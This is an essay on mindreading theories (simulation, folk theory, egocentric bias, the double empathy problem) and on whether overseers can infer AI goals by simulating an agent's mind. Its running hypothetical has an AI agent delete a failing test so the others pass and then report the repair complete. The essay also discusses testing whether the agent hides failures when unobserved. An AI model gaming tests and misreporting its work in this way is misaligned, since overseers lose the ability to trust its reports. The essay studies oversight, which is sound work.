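# Can people predict an AI's goals by simulating its mind?

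## How people work out what others want and believe

In philosophy and psychology, mindreading means working out what another agent believes, wants or intends, by any method. People do it all day with one another, and now with AI systems too. Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can edit files and run commands, to repair some software. One of the software's automatic tests keeps failing. The agent deletes the test, the remaining tests pass, and the agent reports that the repair is complete. An overseer, a person responsible for judging what an AI system is trying to do and whether to trust it, reads the log and asks what the agent wanted.

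Several explanations for the deletion fit the log. The agent may have thought the test no longer matched the software. It may have wanted all the tests to pass by the shortest route, or it may have wanted the overseer to think the repair had worked. The deletion alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but they predict different behavior in other situations. An agent that thought the test was outdated should leave a clearly current test alone, while an agent that just wanted all the tests to pass should delete or weaken that one too. An explanation becomes more trustworthy when it correctly predicts what the agent does in such new cases.

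People usually succeed in working out what others want and believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that the only ones left are at the grocery store. Anyone who knows this can explain why Steve has left home, predict where he is heading and arrange to meet him there. There is more disagreement about how people do this. The older view is that they apply a body of everyday knowledge about minds. In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed that people use their own minds as a model of the other person's, and Alvin Goldman soon became the best-known defender of the idea.

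### Simulation

Gordon began with how people predict their own behaviour. *The Mental Simulation Debate* (Davies, 1994) quotes his example of a man who imagines hearing footsteps in the basement and asks himself, "what shall I do now?" The man pretends only that he hears the sound. He answers using his real beliefs and feelings, including that such a sound would be unlikely without an intruder and that an intruder would be awful. He reaches a decision much as he would if the sound were real, but he doesn't act on it.

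Predicting somebody else takes more work. The predictor first sets aside any of their own beliefs and desires that the target (the person or system whose mind they are trying to read) does not share. They then pretend to have the target's beliefs and desires, and use their own decision-making process to reach a decision. Philosophers say that this process runs "off-line", because no action follows. Finally, the predictor attributes the decision to the target. A chess player who asks what she would do in her opponent's place is simulating in this sense, and she needs no theory of how chess players decide.

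The hard part is setting aside one's own views. The same entry describes a voter who finds candidate A the obvious choice and wonders how an acquaintance will vote. When the voter imagines being in the acquaintance's situation, the answer is still candidate A. To arrive at candidate B, the voter has to recall things the acquaintance has said, or oddities of dress and diet, and try to imagine the outlook behind them, as an actor does with a part. People who skip such corrections are projecting, which means they assume without checking that their own states, or regularities that hold for people, also apply to the target. Simulation theorists expect this error to be common, and psychologists have used people's errors as evidence about which method people rely on.

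The overseer sees an action and wants to know the goal behind it. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon argues that people answer such questions by running their own planner, the process that turns goals and beliefs into actions, in reverse. They try out possible goals and beliefs until the planner produces the action they saw. (Psychologists have also written this kind of inference as a formula.) If a walker steps off the path and there is a puddle ahead, an observer who dislikes wet feet can immediately guess why. Gordon concludes that observers should start from their own beliefs and desires and change them as the evidence demands. This is a better starting point than a blank slate, because most people see the puddle and would rather not stand in it, but observers still have to make changes to allow for people who differ from them.

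Gordon thinks this arrangement suited the small groups in which early humans lived, because their members shared surroundings and largely agreed on what was frightening or attractive. He allows that projecting onto people from a very different culture might predict little of their behaviour without extensive correction. His later *Rethinking the Simulation Theory* (2025) bases the case on the same idea, that the brain saves effort by reusing machinery it already has and correcting only where it must.

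An overseer who simulates the test-deleting agent imagines being told to make the tests pass, with one test that keeps failing and the power to delete files. The simulation produces the decision a human would make. Most programmers would delete the test if they thought it was wrong, or if they were taking a shortcut and hoped nobody would look. So the overseer interprets the deletion as either an honest mistake or a deceit, because those are the reasons a person would have done it.

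### Folk theory

The older account compares mindreading to grammar. Speakers can tell whether a sentence of their language is grammatical although few could state the rules, and on this account people have a similar unspoken knowledge of minds. This knowledge is usually called "folk psychology", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) identifies at least three senses of the term, including the capacity to predict behaviour and a theory in the brain that might underlie that capacity. Here, "folk theory" means the everyday generalisations about beliefs, desires and actions that people use to explain and predict behaviour.

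One generalisation in folk theory is that, other things being equal, a person who wants an outcome and believes a certain action will bring it about will decide to take that action. Another is that a person with working eyes who looks towards an object in good light will see it. An observer who knows that a neighbour wants a newspaper, and that the neighbour believes the corner shop sells it, can deduce that the neighbour will go there, without considering what the observer would do in the neighbour's place. Folk theory and simulation differ in the same way as two methods of predicting how an aircraft will fly. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics, as in folk theory, or build a model and test it, as in simulation, where the predictor's own mind serves as the model.

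Supporters of folk theory disagree about where the generalisations come from. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman hold that children build them the way scientists build theories, by gathering evidence and forming and revising hypotheses. Others, including the philosopher Peter Carruthers, think the core is innate and matures in a part of the mind specialised for understanding others. People could presumably extend a learned theory to machines by watching enough of them, whereas an innate one might be harder to revise.

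The rule about desires and actions implies only that the agent wanted something and believed that deleting the test would achieve it. To work out what the agent wanted, the overseer needs narrower generalisations from experience with workers, for instance that workers who remove the evidence of a failure usually know they have failed.

Folk theory also leaves gaps that the observer has to fill. The philosophers Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, imagine that Nichols has to predict whom Stich would expect to become president if Bill Clinton died. Stich would expect Al Gore, but only if he knows that Gore is vice-president. The two have never discussed this, so Nichols assumes that Stich shares his own belief. Even a predictor who works entirely by rules may therefore start by assuming that the target knows what the predictor knows.

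### The false-belief task and mixed views

In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a test that a child could not pass by assuming that everyone sees the world as the child does. In a classic version, a child watches two dolls, Sally and Anne. Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves. Anne moves the ball to a box. Sally returns, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the ball. Four-year-olds typically give the right answer, the basket, while three-year-olds typically choose the box, where the ball really is.

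Even infants may have some understanding of what others believe. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when an actor reached for a toy somewhere other than where the actor had last seen it. According to a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry revised in 2017, researchers still disagreed about whether looking times show an understanding of belief.

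Both accounts can explain why children come to pass the spoken task. Gopnik and Wellman think that the child replaces one theory of the mind with a better one between about two and a half and four. The psychologist Paul Harris thinks that the child's imagination becomes flexible enough to take up a position unlike the child's own. Davies finds both explanations acceptable. The task therefore gives little reason to prefer either method, but it isolates a mistake that adults can also make. For example, an overseer may know that the deleted test guarded against a serious fault and forget that the agent had no way of knowing this.

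By 2017 the consensus was that people both simulate and theorise, though the evidence did not show how much each contributes. People can use both in one prediction. Someone who knows that Jimmy is happy whenever he finds a dollar, and that he has just found one, can deduce that he is happy without imagining anything. But the rule has exceptions, and people may notice them by putting themselves in Jimmy's place. Davies mentions the reverse arrangement, in which people use simulation to suggest what a person might do and folk theory to check the suggestion.

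Stich and Nichols go further and call the debate pointless, because the word "simulation" covers very different things. If Stich wants to predict what Nichols will get when adding 123, 456 and 789, he can do the sum himself. This relies on their minds being alike, but it involves no pretending. They propose asking which process people use for which prediction. That is also the better question to ask about machines, because one kind of inference may work for them while another fails.

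### What each method needs from the target

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used a suspension bridge to illustrate the objection to simulation that matters most for unfamiliar minds. A person who pretends to be a bridge in a high wind will use their knowledge of physics to imagine what happens. Nothing in the person works like a bridge, so they are applying a theory rather than simulating the bridge. Dennett thought that pretending to have another person's beliefs was no different. Heal and Goldman replied that it was very different, because human minds are similar enough for one person's decisions to stand in for another's. Their reply concedes that people can't simulate bridges this way. It is an open question where AI systems fall between human minds and bridges.

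Davies quotes Goldman's two conditions for simulation. The process that drives the simulation must be the same as the one that drives the target, or relevantly similar to it, and both must start from the same or relevantly similar states. Stich and Nichols once argued that a prediction that meets both conditions has to be right. They later conceded to Heal that a predictor's mood, or a stray belief about what the target will do, can still make the prediction wrong.

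Wrong inputs are the milder problem, because better information can correct them. Stich and Nichols imagine a predictor who wrongly believes that all devout Catholics expect to go to hell if they work in a hospital that performs abortions. This predictor's simulation of a Catholic doctor weighing a job offer may run perfectly and still give the wrong answer. A dissimilar planner is a worse problem, because the predictor can know all of the target's beliefs and desires and still reach a different decision than the target would. An AI system would defeat simulation in this way if it had alien cognition, meaning that it gets from evidence and goals to action differently from humans, in ways the observer does not know.

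The observer might not notice, either. The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that simulators must at least assume that people are alike, which is already a piece of theory. Simulation theorists have answered that people only have to be alike, and the simulator doesn't have to believe that they are. This answer seems right, but if simulation runs without any check on likeness, it will run just as smoothly on a target unlike the simulator, and the result will feel just as convincing.

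The simulator and its target need not have the same hardware. Heal imagines that people have two decision mechanisms that follow the same logical principles, one for real beliefs and one for imagined ones. She holds that the second could still simulate the first. If she is right, an AI's silicon hardware would not by itself stop people from simulating it, as long as the AI reaches the same decisions they would from the same beliefs and desires.

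Folk theory requires generalisations that cover the target, but the observer does not have to resemble it. Where the generalisations are mistaken about some process or don't cover it, predictions of any decision which that process affects will probably be wrong. Most people's generalisations about wanting and believing come from human beings. An overseer can correct them for AI systems by observation, but only after finding out which ones have failed.

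Heal claims less for simulation than Goldman does. She thinks it works when one thought leads to another and the two are "rationally or intelligibly linked". For example, if a friend wants sushi and believes that calling a certain restaurant will get some, a predictor can work out that the friend will call just by thinking the matter through. If the friend has taken a drug, thinking it through doesn't help, and the predictor needs facts about what the drug does to people. *Co-Cognition and Off-Line Simulation* (Heal, 2009) distinguishes two versions of the simulationist view. One is a claim about how certain abilities of a thinker are related, which one can establish by reflection. The other is a hypothesis about the underlying machinery, which needs experiments. Heal has long argued for the first.

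Her restriction usefully divides the overseer's problem into two cases. If the agent deleted the test because the specification had changed and the test still checked for the old result, the overseer can retrace that step regardless of the machinery that produced it. If the agent deleted it because past training had strengthened whatever tended to come before the tests passing, the cause is more like the drug, and the overseer could not find it by retracing reasons.

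Stich and Nichols suspect that Heal counts as "rational" whatever people happen to predict well. They cite an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about two travellers who reach the airport half an hour late. One learns that his flight left on time, the other that his flight was delayed and left five minutes ago. Asked who is more upset, 96% of subjects chose the man who had missed his flight by five minutes, and they are probably right. But people fail to predict that owning a mug will raise the price they ask for it, and neither reaction is obviously more rational than the other. Stich and Nichols would drop the word "rational" and say that some mental processes accept pretended inputs while others do not, and that only experiments can show which do. Their objection is fair for borderline cases like these, but it does not affect the contrast between the sushi and the drug. Their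 proposal also gives an overseer less to go on, because a list of the human processes that accept pretended inputs would not show which of them an AI system shares.

### The intentional stance

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett proposes predicting a target's behavior by treating it as a rational agent, which doesn't require its mechanism to resemble the observer's. The observer works out what the target ought to believe, given what it has been able to learn, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. They then predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. A chess player who knows nothing about a program's code can still predict that it will capture an undefended queen. Dennett holds that if such predictions keep succeeding, the program has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

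The intentional stance is judged by how well it predicts behavior, which is what an overseer needs, but it also depends heavily on the target. A chess program has one obvious goal and a fixed board, whereas the agent's deletion of the test is rational under every reading the overseer started with. The observer has to settle on a goal before the stance yields a definite prediction, and a goal chosen to fit one action may not predict the next. The stance also misleads when the target is not rational. In that case, Dennett advises falling back on how the thing was designed to work, or on its physics. A language model's design helps less with this than one might hope.

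### How developers train language models

A language model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of mostly human writing, changing the numbers slightly after each error. They then train it to act as an assistant or agent, partly with examples of good answers and partly with ratings from people or other models. For work such as programming, an automatic check often scores the result, and training strengthens whatever led to a high score.

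We can't tell from this history how human-like the model is. Learning to predict what people write rewards a model for capturing how people reason, so it may have acquired something close to a human way of planning. But training adjusts a model based on its outputs, and very different internal processes can produce the same outputs in training and different ones elsewhere. The agent may have deleted the test because it had learned from programmers who remove outdated tests, or because deleting tests had raised its score at some point in training.

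## Children and adults who assume others know and want what they do

People may mispredict an AI system because it makes decisions in an unfamiliar way. Two people differ far less in how they turn beliefs and desires into action, yet they also mispredict each other, often by assuming that the other person shares their knowledge, tastes or intentions. Psychologists call this an egocentric error, which does not imply selfishness.

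### Crackers and broccoli

Children assume others share their desires before they can talk about what anyone wants. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, tested 81 children aged 14 months and 78 aged 18 months. Each child had 45 seconds to taste crackers and raw broccoli, and 93% preferred the crackers. The experimenter then tasted both foods. With half the children she showed delight at the crackers and disgust at the broccoli, and with the rest she did the reverse, saying "Eww!" at the crackers. She then held out her hand midway between the two bowls and asked for some, so the child had to use her earlier reactions to work out which food she wanted.

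When the experimenter liked broccoli, 87% of the 14-month-olds who gave her anything gave her crackers, compared with 31% of the 18-month-olds. When her taste matched the child's, 72% of the younger children and 76% of the older ones chose correctly.

The 87% comes from only eight children, though, seven of whom offered crackers when the experimenter wanted broccoli. Two thirds of the younger group handed over nothing, and holding back was more common in this condition. Repacholi and Gopnik suggest that some of those who held back had noticed the odd preference but did not know what to make of it. The results for the older group are firmer, and they suggest that children stop making this mistake at around 18 months. When tastes differed, the younger half of the 18-month-olds gave the wrong food 50% of the time, and the older half only 8%.

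### The curse of knowledge

Children take at least another year to understand that people's beliefs differ as well as their tastes. In the false-belief task, a three-year-old who knows where the ball is expects Sally to know too. The psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom attribute part of this difficulty to the "curse of knowledge", a tendency to let what we know bias our judgement of what a less informed person knows. In *Children Are Cursed* (2003), they asked three- to five-year-olds what other people knew. The children made mistakes only when they knew more than the other person, and the younger ones made more of them. If they had simply been confused about what knowledge is, they should also have made mistakes when they knew less.

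Adults pass the standard task so easily that it can't reveal any remaining bias, so Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, gave them a similar problem with a more sensitive measure. The story was about a girl called Vicki, her violin and four containers of different colours. Adults who knew the outcome were worse at judging what Vicki would believe about it. The size of the bias depended on how plausible it was that she would act in line with what the adults knew.

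The same thing can happen in conversation. In an experiment by Boaz Keysar and colleagues, published in 2000, one person told another how to move objects around an array of boxes. The listener could see a few objects that the speaker couldn't. If the speaker asks for "the top vase" while a barrier hides the highest one from her, she must mean the next one down. *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) reports that most listeners looked first at objects that only they could see, and occasionally reached for them, before finding the right one.

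This experiment may exaggerate how much of the difficulty comes from reading minds. Adults make similar mistakes when there is no speaker to consider and they only have to follow a rule, such as never choosing an item in front of a barrier, so some of the difficulty must come from having to ignore an object in plain view.

### Anchoring and adjustment

Epley, Morewedge and Keysar (2004), in *Perspective taking in children and adults*, compared the eye movements of children and adults in a task of this kind. Both groups were equally likely to look first at the object that only they could see, but the adults were better at moving on to the object the speaker meant. As people grow up, they seem to get better at correcting their first reaction without the reaction itself changing much.

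Surtees and Apperly found a similar pattern with a different task in *Egocentrism and Automatic Perspective Taking in Children and Adults*. Their 136 participants, adults and children aged six to ten, found it harder to judge another person's view when it differed from their own. Adults did better overall, but the difference in views hindered them no less than it hindered the children. Participants also found it harder to report their own view when the other person's differed. They evidently registered the other person's view even when nobody had asked about it, and had trouble keeping the two views separate.

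Epley and colleagues explain adult errors by a process called anchoring and adjustment. People start from their own view, the anchor, and ask whether the other person could plausibly share it. If not, they adjust it and check again, stopping at the first answer that seems plausible. Usually a range of answers would seem plausible, and people stop at the edge nearest their own view, so their estimates tend to be too close to that view.

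Some people can report doing this. In an earlier study, students put on a T-shirt with an embarrassing picture of a singer such as Vanilla Ice and overestimated how many people in the room could identify him. Nearly three quarters remembered considering another number first, and 72% of those had started with a higher one.

If correction takes effort, people in a hurry should do less of it. Epley and colleagues had 96 students read about a man called Tom, who had either loved or hated a comedian, and then hear Tom's message urging a friend to see "how hilarious he really is". The students had to predict whether the friend, who didn't know Tom's opinion, would take the message as sarcastic. Tom's opinion should make no difference to the prediction, because the friend hears the same words either way. It made very little difference among students who took their time. They expected the friend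 to hear sarcasm in 50% of cases when they knew Tom had disliked the event, and in 45% when they knew he had enjoyed it. Among students with a three-second limit, the figures were 66% and 28%. These hurried students also took longer to answer when their answer didn't match what they knew of Tom's opinion, about 1.0 seconds against 0.8 when it did.

Offering a prize for accuracy also helped. In another of the experiments, 61 students tasted Coke and Pepsi, knowing which was which, and estimated how many people could tell them apart without being told. In a pilot test only 50% could, which is no better than guessing. The students' average estimate was 65%, but it was 54% among those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate answer.

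Time and effort worked here because the students all knew that the friend had not heard Tom's opinion and that other tasters would not see the labels. People can't adjust for a difference they don't know about. Epley and colleagues also doubt that people always start from their own view. People may already know what a close friend thinks, and when they judge members of a very different group, their own view may seem irrelevant or a stereotype may come to mind first.

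### The argument from error

Simulation theorists expect egocentric errors. Goldman attributes them to simulators failing to keep some of their own beliefs and desires out of the pretence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls keeping them out "quarantining".

Critics of simulation base their "argument from error" on a different sort of mistake, in which people fail to predict something they would do themselves. Suppose human decision-making has a quirk that few people know about. Anyone who predicts others by running their own decision-making should reproduce the quirk without having heard of it. If the quirk is missing from their predictions, they were probably relying on a theory that leaves it out.

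People's failure to foresee that they will ask a higher price for a mug once they own it looks like a good example. The higher price is an instance of the endowment effect, the tendency to value an object more after acquiring it. Loewenstein and Adler, in *The Prediction of Tastes* (1995), gave three reasons for expecting people to mispredict this effect. First, social scientists took surprisingly long to discover it, given its size. Second, it disappears when people value something on another person's behalf. Third, other studies had found that people underestimate how quickly they will adapt to changes such as winning a lottery.

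Stich and Nichols based their own case on a related experiment. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer sold one-dollar tickets for a football pool to office workers, letting some choose their ticket and giving others no choice. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Stich and Nichols described the experiment to students, who predicted no significant difference. Goldman and Harris replied that the students had started from the wrong inputs, because Langer's buyers each knew about only one way of getting a ticket and had owned their ticket for days, whereas the students heard about both ways and answered within a minute or two.

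Nichols, Stich and colleagues, in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, accepted the criticism and ran a better test. They first reproduced the effect with 30 people and only a few minutes' delay, getting average prices of $6.29 from people who chose their lottery ticket and $1.60 from those who did not. They then filmed two versions of an actor taking part, one in which he chose his ticket and one in which he was given it, and showed each version to a new group. The 77 viewers predicted $7.82 for the man who chose and $9.37 for the man who did not, a difference that was not statistically significant and was in the opposite direction from the real effect. With a few absurdly high guesses removed, the figures were $4.62 and $3.47, still not a significant difference.

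This evidence is weaker than it looks. The effect came from 15 people in each condition, and Anton Kühberger and colleagues had considerable difficulty reproducing it. In *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995) conceded that the effect needed more study, but pointed out that it had appeared in their experiment and that their viewers had not predicted it. Goldman can also still reply that watching a man pick a ticket may not produce whatever attachment comes from picking one. But the more often simulation theorists use this reply, the less their theory predicts, since they could excuse any failure by saying that the predictor lacked the right feeling.

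Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, found evidence for both sides. Across their studies, owners and buyers each overestimated how close the other's valuation was to their own. If both groups had applied the same faulty theory, one that ignores ownership, they should have made the same prediction about the same person. Instead their predictions were pulled towards their own valuations, as Goldman would expect. But leaked states don't explain why neither group allowed for the gap. The critics explain this better, by arguing that people's everyday ideas about value leave out the effect of ownership. Predictors probably start from their own valuation and don't correct it because they don't know about the endowment effect.

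### Errors that do not resemble the observer

The neuroscientist Rebecca Saxe makes a stronger version of the argument in *Against simulation* (2005). She grants that leaked knowledge explains the curse of knowledge, but her examples are errors in the opposite direction from what the observer knows or does.

In one of them, a child and an adult sit in front of a round dish of red and green beads and a square dish of yellow ones. Someone moves a bead from the round dish into a bag, out of sight. The child knows the bead is green, but the adult doesn't. When asked what colour the adult thinks it is, four-year-olds overwhelmingly say red. A child who simulated the adult well would say that the adult doesn't know, and a child who attributed their own knowledge to the adult would say green. None of the children say yellow, so they aren't guessing at random. Saxe concludes that they are applying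 the false rule that people who don't know something get it wrong.

Adults do something similar. Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich asked married people how often they were responsible for various good and bad events in the marriage, and how their spouse would answer. People claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but predicted that their spouses would claim more of the good and less of the bad. If they had assumed their spouses would answer as they did, they would have predicted even-handed answers. They seem to have relied instead on the common belief that people flatter themselves. Students who had never met the couples expected even more self-flattery.

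Short and Riggs (2016), in *Defending simulation theory against the argument from error*, reply to several of Saxe's examples, including Stanley Milgram's 1963 experiment, in which 26 of 40 participants obeyed orders to give what they believed was the strongest electric shock available. Fourteen psychology students who had read a detailed description of the experiment predicted that at most 3 people in 100 would go that far. Short and Riggs argue that the students were calm and had nobody in a white coat giving them orders, so their simulation left out the pressure to obey. They add that even people who watched from hiding, and knew that the shocks were fake, could hardly believe what they saw. This fits their explanation, because the watchers weren't under pressure either, but it fits Saxe's equally well, because watchers with a false belief about how people respond to authority would also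 find the obedience hard to believe.

One way to separate the two is to change how predictors themselves decide and see whether their predictions change too. *Deciding to simulate* (Stuchlý, Bavard and Gluth, 2026) did this with gambling. Participants first made many choices between a small certain payoff and a larger risky one. One group saw mostly attractive gambles and the other mostly poor ones, which should make an average gamble look worse to the first group and better to the second. The participants were presumably unaware of this shift, so it couldn't have been part of their theory of other people. Both groups then predicted how someone else would choose among the same average gambles.

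The group used to poor gambles predicted more risk-taking by an average stranger, as simulation theorists would expect, and by a person described as cautious. The groups' predictions for a person described as a risk-seeker did not differ significantly, and no longer correlated with participants' own taste for risk. However, the shift was weaker when participants chose for themselves, and fell just short of statistical significance. The people whose choices they predicted were also imaginary, so the experiment shows how participants made their predictions, but not whether the predictions were right. Still, it is good evidence that people use their own decision-making to predict some people's choices and do something else for others.

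Saxe would accept that mixture, since she allows that people may use a theory to choose the inputs to a simulation. She objects to pure simulation, in which the observer needs no beliefs about how minds work, and the bead and marriage studies are good evidence against it.

### Which errors more information corrects

When observers' own mental states leak into their predictions, the errors resemble the observer, so observers in different positions should disagree. In one experiment that Short and Riggs discuss, students said whether they would walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "REPENT". Those who agreed thought 60% of their fellow students would wear it, while those who refused thought 27% would. If observers instead rely on a wrong theory of how people think, their errors resemble what their culture or textbooks teach about people. Observers with the same background should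 then make the same mistake whatever their own position, so their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

More information about the target's situation mainly helps correct leaked states. Someone who learns that the speaker can't see the top vase knows to ignore that vase, although they still need the time and motivation to do it. The same information does much less to correct a wrong theory, because the observer uses the theory to interpret it. The viewers who watched a man choose his ticket later remembered that he had chosen it, but still didn't expect him to ask for more. Knowing the person may help a little, since spouses were less cynical than strangers, though still too cynical.

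Observers correct a wrong theory by comparing the predictions they made beforehand with a record of what such targets actually do. Even then, people can explain the record away. In *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange*, Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2001) describe how hard people find it to learn about the endowment effect, and how misunderstanding it leads to enmity and a sense of unfairness. A buyer who meets a surprisingly high price can decide that the seller is greedy and go on believing that ownership makes no difference to how much people value things.

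The overseer of the test-deleting agent could make either mistake. If she forgets that the agent had no way of knowing what the test was for, she can correct herself by checking which files it had opened. If she believes that anyone who removes the evidence of a failure knows they have failed, she can read the whole log without finding anything that contradicts her. She could better test this belief by checking what it predicts in a new case. An agent that is hiding its failures should delete fewer tests when it knows that somebody will review every deletion.

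## Non-autistic people judging the minds of autistic people

People also misread each other when they express themselves differently. Psychologists have studied this most closely in autism, a lifelong condition that clinicians diagnose from difficulties in social communication and either repetitive behaviour or unusually narrow interests. For decades, psychologists mainly studied how well autistic people understand non-autistic people, but more recently they have also studied the reverse.

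### The claim of mind-blindness

In 1985 the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the false-belief task with Sally and her ball to autistic children. Most of them failed. Most typically developing children passed, and so did most children of comparable mental age with Down's syndrome, so a general learning difficulty could not easily explain the result. The psychologists proposed that autistic children lack a "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. Baron-Cohen later called this lack "mind-blindness".

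But some autistic people pass such tests, and the tests have proved unreliable. *Mindreading beliefs in same- and cross-neurotype interactions* (Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson, 2023) cites a review that found that results often fail to replicate and that the results of different mindreading tests don't agree. If autistic people lacked a single ability that all these tests measured, the results should agree.

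Most of the research also tested only how well autistic people read non-autistic people, and not the reverse. In one popular test, viewers watch two triangles move around a screen as if one were, say, coaxing or mocking the other, and describe what is happening. As Edey, Cook and colleagues (2016) explain in *Interaction Takes Two*, a non-autistic graphic artist designed the standard animations. An autistic viewer who does badly may be poor at reading minds in general, or only at reading people who express themselves as that artist does. To find out which, researchers also needed animations made by autistic people, and non-autistic viewers to interpret them.

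### The double empathy problem

The autistic sociologist Damian Milton argued in 2012 that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. He called this the double empathy problem and defined it as a "disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors" (quoted in *The social self*). It can arise between any two people, and it gets worse the more differently they perceive the world.

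*Overcoming the Double Empathy Problem Within Pairs of Autistic and Non-autistic Adults* summarises Milton's explanation of why autistic people usually get the blame for these breakdowns. Non-autistic people seldom have them with one another, or repair them easily, so when one happens with an autistic person, they conclude that the autistic person caused it. But they would have the same experience if the mismatch between the two people were the cause, so the experience doesn't show whose fault it is.

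Milton based the idea on his own experience, anecdotes and a little qualitative research, so others had to test it. Sheppard, Webb and Wilkinson derive two predictions from the idea: non-autistic people should be worse at reading autistic people than at reading each other, and autistic people should, arguably, read each other about as well as non-autistic people read each other.

### Faces, triangles and stories

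In *How easy is it to read the minds of people with Autism*, Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues (2016) secretly filmed 40 boys and young men, half of them autistic, as they reacted to a researcher. The researcher told some of them a joke, kept others waiting while texting, described a series of mishaps to a third group and complimented the rest. Thirty non-autistic adults watched the researcher act out all four situations. They then saw silent clips of the reactions, each about seven seconds long, and had to say which situation each person was in.

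The viewers were better at this when the person was not autistic. The gap, measured in standard deviations (*d*), was 0.87 for waiting, 1.14 for compliments and 1.56 for the mishaps. By convention, psychologists count 0.8 as large. The gap for the joke was 0.28, the only one that was not statistically significant. Nobody had told the viewers that some of the people were autistic, and none of the viewers guessed.

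Twenty new viewers rated the same clips and found the autistic people less expressive only when they received compliments, although the standard diagnostic manual describes autism as involving a lack of facial expression. Viewers still read the autistic people less well in the waiting and mishap clips, so a lack of expression doesn't explain the difficulty there. Another 20 people described the reactions in their own words. They mentioned thoughts and feelings slightly more often for the autistic people (*d* = 0.36), so they weren't treating the autistic people's faces as blank.

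Edey and colleagues found a similar gap using the triangles. They asked autistic and non-autistic adults to act out coaxing, mocking, seducing and surprising by moving two triangles with magnets under a table. The autistic people's triangles moved more jerkily, with more abrupt changes in acceleration. Months later, 24 non-autistic and 22 autistic adults rated how strongly each animation suggested each of the four words. Each animation's score was its rating for the right word minus its average rating for the other three.

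Non-autistic viewers scored higher on animations made by non-autistic people than on those made by autistic people (*d* = 0.66). The difficulty seems to lie in the movement, because other non-autistic people understood both groups equally well when the animators explained in words what they were going to do with the triangles. Edey and colleagues suggest that people learn to interpret movements partly by making them, and so find it easiest to interpret the movements of people who move as they do. This resembles simulation, in that observers use themselves as the model.

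If that explanation is right and autistic people move like one another, autistic viewers should have done best with autistic animations, but they did about equally well with both kinds. Perhaps autistic people's movements also differ from each other's, or perhaps these viewers had plenty of practice from years among non-autistic people. The contrast between the two groups of viewers was only just significant (*p* = 0.048), so it needs repeating with more people.

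In *Do you feel me?*, Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024) gave observers more to go on than a silent clip or a pair of triangles. They showed 81 adults from the general population videos of autistic and non-autistic people recounting emotional events from their own lives. Viewers continuously rated the intensity of the narrator's emotion, and the researchers measured accuracy by correlating these ratings with the narrator's own. Viewers were less accurate with autistic narrators, and whether the narrator was autistic explained about 11% of the variation in accuracy that other factors did not explain. The average correlation for happy stories was 0.78 with autistic narrators and 0.87 with non-autistic narrators, and for sad stories it was 0.86 and 0.91. The difference was not significant for angry, fearful or neutral stories.

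These viewers still recognized much of what the autistic narrators felt. They also reported stronger sensations in their own bodies when watching autistic narrators than when watching non-autistic ones, especially during stories about anger and fear. But there were only two narrators of each kind, so the gap could reflect the habits of one or two people.

Cheang and colleagues also came close to testing Milton's claim that misunderstanding grows with difference. They grouped viewers by their scores on a questionnaire about autistic traits. If the claim is right, viewers with many such traits should have had less trouble with the autistic narrators, but the gap did not vary significantly between the groups. Questionnaire scores are a rough guide to how alike two people are. The highest- and lowest-scoring groups also had about 20 viewers each, so the researchers could have missed a modest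 effect. Still, the claim that errors grow steadily with difference has little experimental support here.

### Passing a story along a chain

The best-known evidence for the double empathy problem came from a version of the children's game Telephone. In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues arranged 72 adults into nine chains of eight. The first person in each chain heard a story about a bear's surreal adventure and retold it to the second, who retold it to the third, and so on. Three chains had only autistic people, three had only non-autistic people, and three alternated between the two.

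On average, people passed on 13.0 of the story's 30 details in the autistic chains, 12.4 in the non-autistic chains and 8.9 in the mixed chains. This looked like strong support for Milton, because autistic people shared information with each other as well as non-autistic people did, and more details were lost only when the two groups were mixed.

Crompton and colleagues say the mixed chains lost information faster, but their regression figures imply the opposite. The first teller in a mixed chain passed on about five and a half fewer details than the first teller in a non-autistic chain, and by the eighth person the gap had narrowed to about one and a half. Every mixed chain began with a non-autistic person, so much of the shortfall arose before any autistic person had told the story. The researchers suggest that these first tellers, who knew their listener was autistic, may have been nervous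 or simplified the story to be helpful. With only three mixed chains, the first tellers may also have happened to have poor memories. The mixed chains still did worse when the researchers counted details as a share of what the first teller had passed on, at 52% against 59% and 64% in the other two kinds of chain, but three chains are very few to rely on.

A much larger follow-up, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025), tested 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in chains of six. A journal accepted the plan before the researchers collected any data, so they could not adjust their predictions afterwards. They used a new story and added a factual passage, and this time half of the mixed chains began with an autistic person.

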